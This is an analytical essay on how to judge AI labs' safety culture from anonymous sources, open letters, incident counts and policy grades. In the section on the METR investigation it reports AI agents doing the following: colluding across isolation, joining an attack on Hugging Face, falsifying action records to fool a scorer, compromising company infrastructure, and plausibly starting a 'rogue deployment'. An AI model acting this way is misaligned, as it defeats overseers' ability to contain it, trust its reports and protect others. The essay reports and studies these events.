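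The public heard from these sources only after they decided to talk and Mills found them. Axios had been looking for such people since at least February. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), an Axios article about an open letter, ended with usernames for Mills and a colleague on the messaging app Signal and an invitation for people at AI labs to get in touch. Nobody outside Axios knows how many of the November sources responded to such an invitation. Those who did had probably been reading about AI risks and wanted to discuss them. If a reporter then asked each of them to suggest a colleague, all two dozen sources could come from one circle of friends.

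Without further assumptions, the share of employees with doubts could be anywhere from 0.2 percent (or less, given the outside sources) to 100 percent. If between 1 and 10 percent of the doubters talked to Mills, the 25 sources would imply 250 to 2,500 doubters, or 2 to 19 percent of the two workforces. If half a percent did, the share would be 38 percent. "Many employees" could describe any of these figures, because even 5 percent of the combined workforce is 665 people.

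The 25 sources may have been describing their colleagues as well as themselves, which could make them more informative. If each knew the views of 40 people, with no overlap, they could describe 1,000 employees, but if they all belonged to two safety teams, they might be describing the same hundred people. Knowing which teams they came from would therefore help a reader more than knowing whether there were 25 or 30 of them.

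Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that the vast majority of people at the company didn't take extinction risk from AI seriously. He called this a guess, and he made it when GPT-5 was the company's main product, before the security incidents of 2026. His guess seems to conflict with what the Axios sources said, but they could all be right, because someone can doubt that a particular model is safe to release without expecting AI to kill everyone.

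Contented employees would have had little reason to call a reporter even if hardly anyone at the labs had doubts, so their silence doesn't help us judge the report. The companies had a much stronger reason to object if it was false, but neither company's statement, as Axios printed it, disputed that the debate was happening. Suppose each company would dispute a false account of an internal debate 70 percent of the time and a true one 20 percent of the time. If they decided independently, the chance that neither would dispute it is 64 percent if the account is true and 9 percent if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 7.

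OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. A spokesperson added that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Documents could confirm that delay, but not the more general assurances in both replies.

It is less clear how many independent witnesses support the claim about containment. All two dozen sources may have heard about a test that only three people ran. The article directly quotes one researcher, who predicted that models "actually smarter than us" would be able to trick people. Mills wrote that the internal models had not yet reached that level. The claim that current models resist control rests on the article's paraphrases of other sources.

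Axios could have answered several of these questions without exposing anyone, by publishing how many sources currently worked at each company, how many had used the models in question, how many disagreed with the main claim, and how many had contacted Axios first. These numbers would have shown readers how far the sources were from a random sample.

### Why the number of critics can't rank the labs

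Ranking AI labs by their number of public critics, even after adjusting for company size, can easily make the lab with the worse safety culture look better.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Public critics | 20 | 5 |
| Concerned staff who speak publicly | 5% | 1% |
| Concerned staff | 400 | 500 |

If lab A has four times as many public critics among its staff as lab B, lab B may still have more concerned employees. This happens whenever concerned staff at lab A are more than four times as likely to speak publicly, which is quite possible. Lab A may have let its staff criticize it for years, while lab B made them sign non-disparagement agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024. Ranking the labs by number of critics would then make lab B look better because it had silenced its staff.

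In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A shortage of critics at Meta would therefore be only weak evidence in its favor.

Open letters can produce different rankings of the same companies within a year. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted the current lab employees who had signed it. The February 2026 letter that Axios covered asked Google and OpenAI to join Anthropic in refusing to let the US government use their AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.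 The July figures in the table come from akrolsmir's copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatures. They are slightly lower than the figures from Trask, who searched the website for company names.

| Letter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, October 2025 | 6 | 4 | 5 (DeepMind only) |
| Limits on military use, February 2026 | – | More than 40 | More than 160 |
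| Tools for pacing AI, July 2026 | 533 | 330 | 191 |

The October figures are too small and too close together to rank the labs. In February, Google had four times as many signers as OpenAI, but its parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so OpenAI's staff were at least five times as likely to sign. In July, Anthropic ranked well above the others.

Between October and July, the number of signers grew about 89-fold at Anthropic and 83-fold at OpenAI. Some people probably became more worried after the attack on Hugging Face. But the July letter also asked for much less and had management's approval, whereas nobody in the leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed the October statement. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the July letter's wording, and employees take very little risk when they sign a text their own company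 helped write.

Accounts from people who have worked at two labs, such as Coxon, who condemned both OpenAI and Anthropic, partly avoid this problem. The person's temperament and standards affect both judgments, so a habitual complainer will complain about both labs. The difference between the two judgments is therefore more informative than either on its own.

People who change labs usually had a reason to leave the first one, which can bias how they compare the two. Suppose labs A and B are equally careful, and everyone who moves rates the lab they left one point lower than the lab they joined. If 30 people moved from A to B and 10 moved from B to A, the average of all 40 comparisons puts B half a point ahead. Averaging each group separately and taking the midpoint of the two averages removes the bias, as long as it is equally large in both groups. This correction isn't possible if everyone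 moved in the same direction, as Coxon, Leike and Ziegler did when they went from OpenAI to Anthropic.

The two experiences also come from different periods. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2026 is comparing companies of different sizes, with models of very different capabilities. They may also own shares in only one of the companies. Their answers would be most useful on specific points, such as who could delay a launch at each lab.

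### From what employees think to what the company does

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, the post Gao commented on, argues that a company could take a risk nearly all its staff would reject. It begins with a company that cares only about money, for which bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad. Suppose this company must choose between a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. If its value is proportional to its market share, the first option costs it 10 percent of its value on average and the second costs 20 percent, so it takes the risk.

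A company acts through people, who would presumably object. The post describes several ways their objections might have no effect, even if nobody plans it.

Hiring can skew what employees believe about risk. Suppose the true risk of a launch is 10 percent, and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. If the company hires only people who put the risk below 5 percent, its staff will on average estimate it at 2.5 percent. They are honest and well-meaning, and a survey would find them content, but the company has not hired the people who would have corrected them.

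Employees who see the danger face a coordination problem. If one refuses to help with the launch, the company can replace that person and launch anyway, so refusing seems pointless unless others refuse too. The post concedes that replacing people causes delays and usually means settling for someone less skilled, and it advises employees not to go along with things they oppose. A company can also divide information among teams. If recognizing a risk requires three facts and three teams each know only one, nobody may be able to raise the alarm.

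These are things that could happen, and the post says it is not an accurate picture of how AI companies work. Gao, who could compare it with his own experience at OpenAI, agreed with some of it. He called selective hiring "very real", mainly because people who worry about extinction refuse to join and those who care a lot often leave from stress. He doubted that divided information had mattered much so far. He thought people didn't really get fired for caring about extinction risk, with the complicated exception of Aschenbrenner, and that more often they felt sidelined and left.

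Gao also wrote that alignment projects get a large boost if their supporters can argue that the work will improve a model's capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. This could push a company's safety research toward short-term problems even if every researcher cared about long-term ones.

Another commenter thought the post had missed an equally important explanation, which is that many employees believe their company, for all its risks, will use its power better than whichever rival would replace it. Such people can be very worried and still support a launch, so a fast schedule doesn't prove that management is ignoring them. The commenter found this reasoning sensible for staff who know their company will use its power well, but was troubled that people at so many labs believe it, because they can't all be right that their own lab is more responsible than the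 average competitor. The post also mentions that the researcher Richard Ngo had made good points against its whole framing.

The argument is hard to test because, as its author warned, anyone who finds no sign of biased hiring can claim that the real mechanism is more indirect. One reader suggested more practical questions, such as how many employees who voiced a serious disagreement are still on the same team two years later. A lab could answer that from its own records, and the answer would be more useful if the lab also checked how many of their less outspoken colleagues had stayed.

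If the post is even partly right, contented employees are weak evidence that a company is careful, and employees' worries don't prove that it is careless, since executives or regulators may already have acted on the same worries. Staff are good witnesses to what happened in a test or a meeting, but the company's decisions are better evidence of its priorities.

### What the companies did

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that it didn't need to pause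 its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

The pause is evidence that OpenAI will delay a model. That month alone makes OpenAI look like the more cautious company, the reverse of the companies' usual reputations. But OpenAI may have slowed down because its model was more dangerous or its controls were weaker. It also released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after the news of the pause, and was rewriting the safety framework at the time. An outsider would have to see what changed before the release to know how much credit OpenAI deserves for the pause.

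These events support part of what the Axios sources said in November. Altman had acknowledged in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment." Anthropic had disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, although it was noticeably better than the company's other models at many internal tasks. So readers could know without anonymous sources that both companies had stronger models than the public could use.

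But the companies did not confirm the sources' explanation. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. It also said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Three months later, the sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, and by then the companies may have had better models.

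### Incidents and outside investigations

The attack on Hugging Face provides the best-documented evidence on whether OpenAI could contain its models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators worked from those messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, so the finding doesn't depend on which employees were willing to talk.

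This strongly supports the claim that the models were difficult to contain in internal tests. The evidence on deception matches the November report less closely. Mills' sources said that the most advanced models sometimes produced false reasoning to satisfy human monitors. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it evaluated to make it look as if they had run a different command. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their task. Tampering with records is serious in either case, but the investigation did not establish that the agents were hiding their reasoning from people.

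The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though it said they were often unreliable. It also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stood by its conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where the report noted it.

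The scope of METR's assignment matters more than the redactions for judging OpenAI's safety culture. The assignment did not include OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. How a company investigates its failures and whether it fixes them are central to its safety culture. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehavior to its root causes and check whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Investigators of safety culture would also have to ask whether any employee had warned about the shared system the agents used to communicate, and what happened to the warning.

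For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with the companies' permission. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. It reached this conclusion using the companies' most capable internal models and confidential information, months before Mills' sources described similar fears.

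Their agreement is more informative than agreement between two employees of one lab, because METR had its own access to the models. But the companies that took part chose to do so, much like employees who speak publicly. METR (2026), again with access to non-public material, also reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. That review doesn't show whether employees were right to worry about a stronger model in November.

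Counting incidents is no better a way to rank labs than counting critics. Suppose one lab has 10 serious incidents and discloses five, while another has 20 and discloses two. The first lab looks worse to the public, even though it had fewer incidents and was more open about them. A lab that doesn't monitor its agents may have nothing to disclose because it hasn't detected its incidents.

### Grades for published policies

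Two assessments compare the companies more systematically. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the evidence. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

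Companies, not their employees, answer the index's 35-question survey. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing policies. The answers can show what a policy says and what a company will claim about it, but not whether an engineer would trust it. Finding that out would take a survey like AIWI's with a random sample. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

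Only five of the nine companies returned the survey, and they are the five with the highest overall scores. For the first time, xAI did not respond, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Companies with poor practices may prefer not to answer, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument would suggest. The companies that did not respond may also have received lower grades because the reviewers had less information about them. According to the index itself, poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

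*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was in things that at least one competitor had already promised to do.

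Anthropic came first in both assessments, but the results aren't independent. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also supplied the index's indicators for safety frameworks and the evidence behind them. Both assessments also give credit for detailed written commitments, which a company may not keep. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

The assessments are most useful for judging the fourth claim in the Axios report, that executives will choose profits over safety. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. These findings show that executives at some labs would be free to put profits ahead of safety, as the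 sources fear.

There is also evidence that the companies have loosened their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic replied to Mills in November that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but saying that it may do so does not restore the earlier commitment.

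Outsiders can also check how companies lobby. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company didn't have one yet and called that "the big issue."

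None of this shows what the executives were thinking. A company might weaken a promise to pause because it wants more revenue, or because it believes that pausing alone would only help a less careful rival. To test the sources' fear directly, an outsider would need records of how often executives overruled safety staff who advised against a launch, and the reasons the executives gave.
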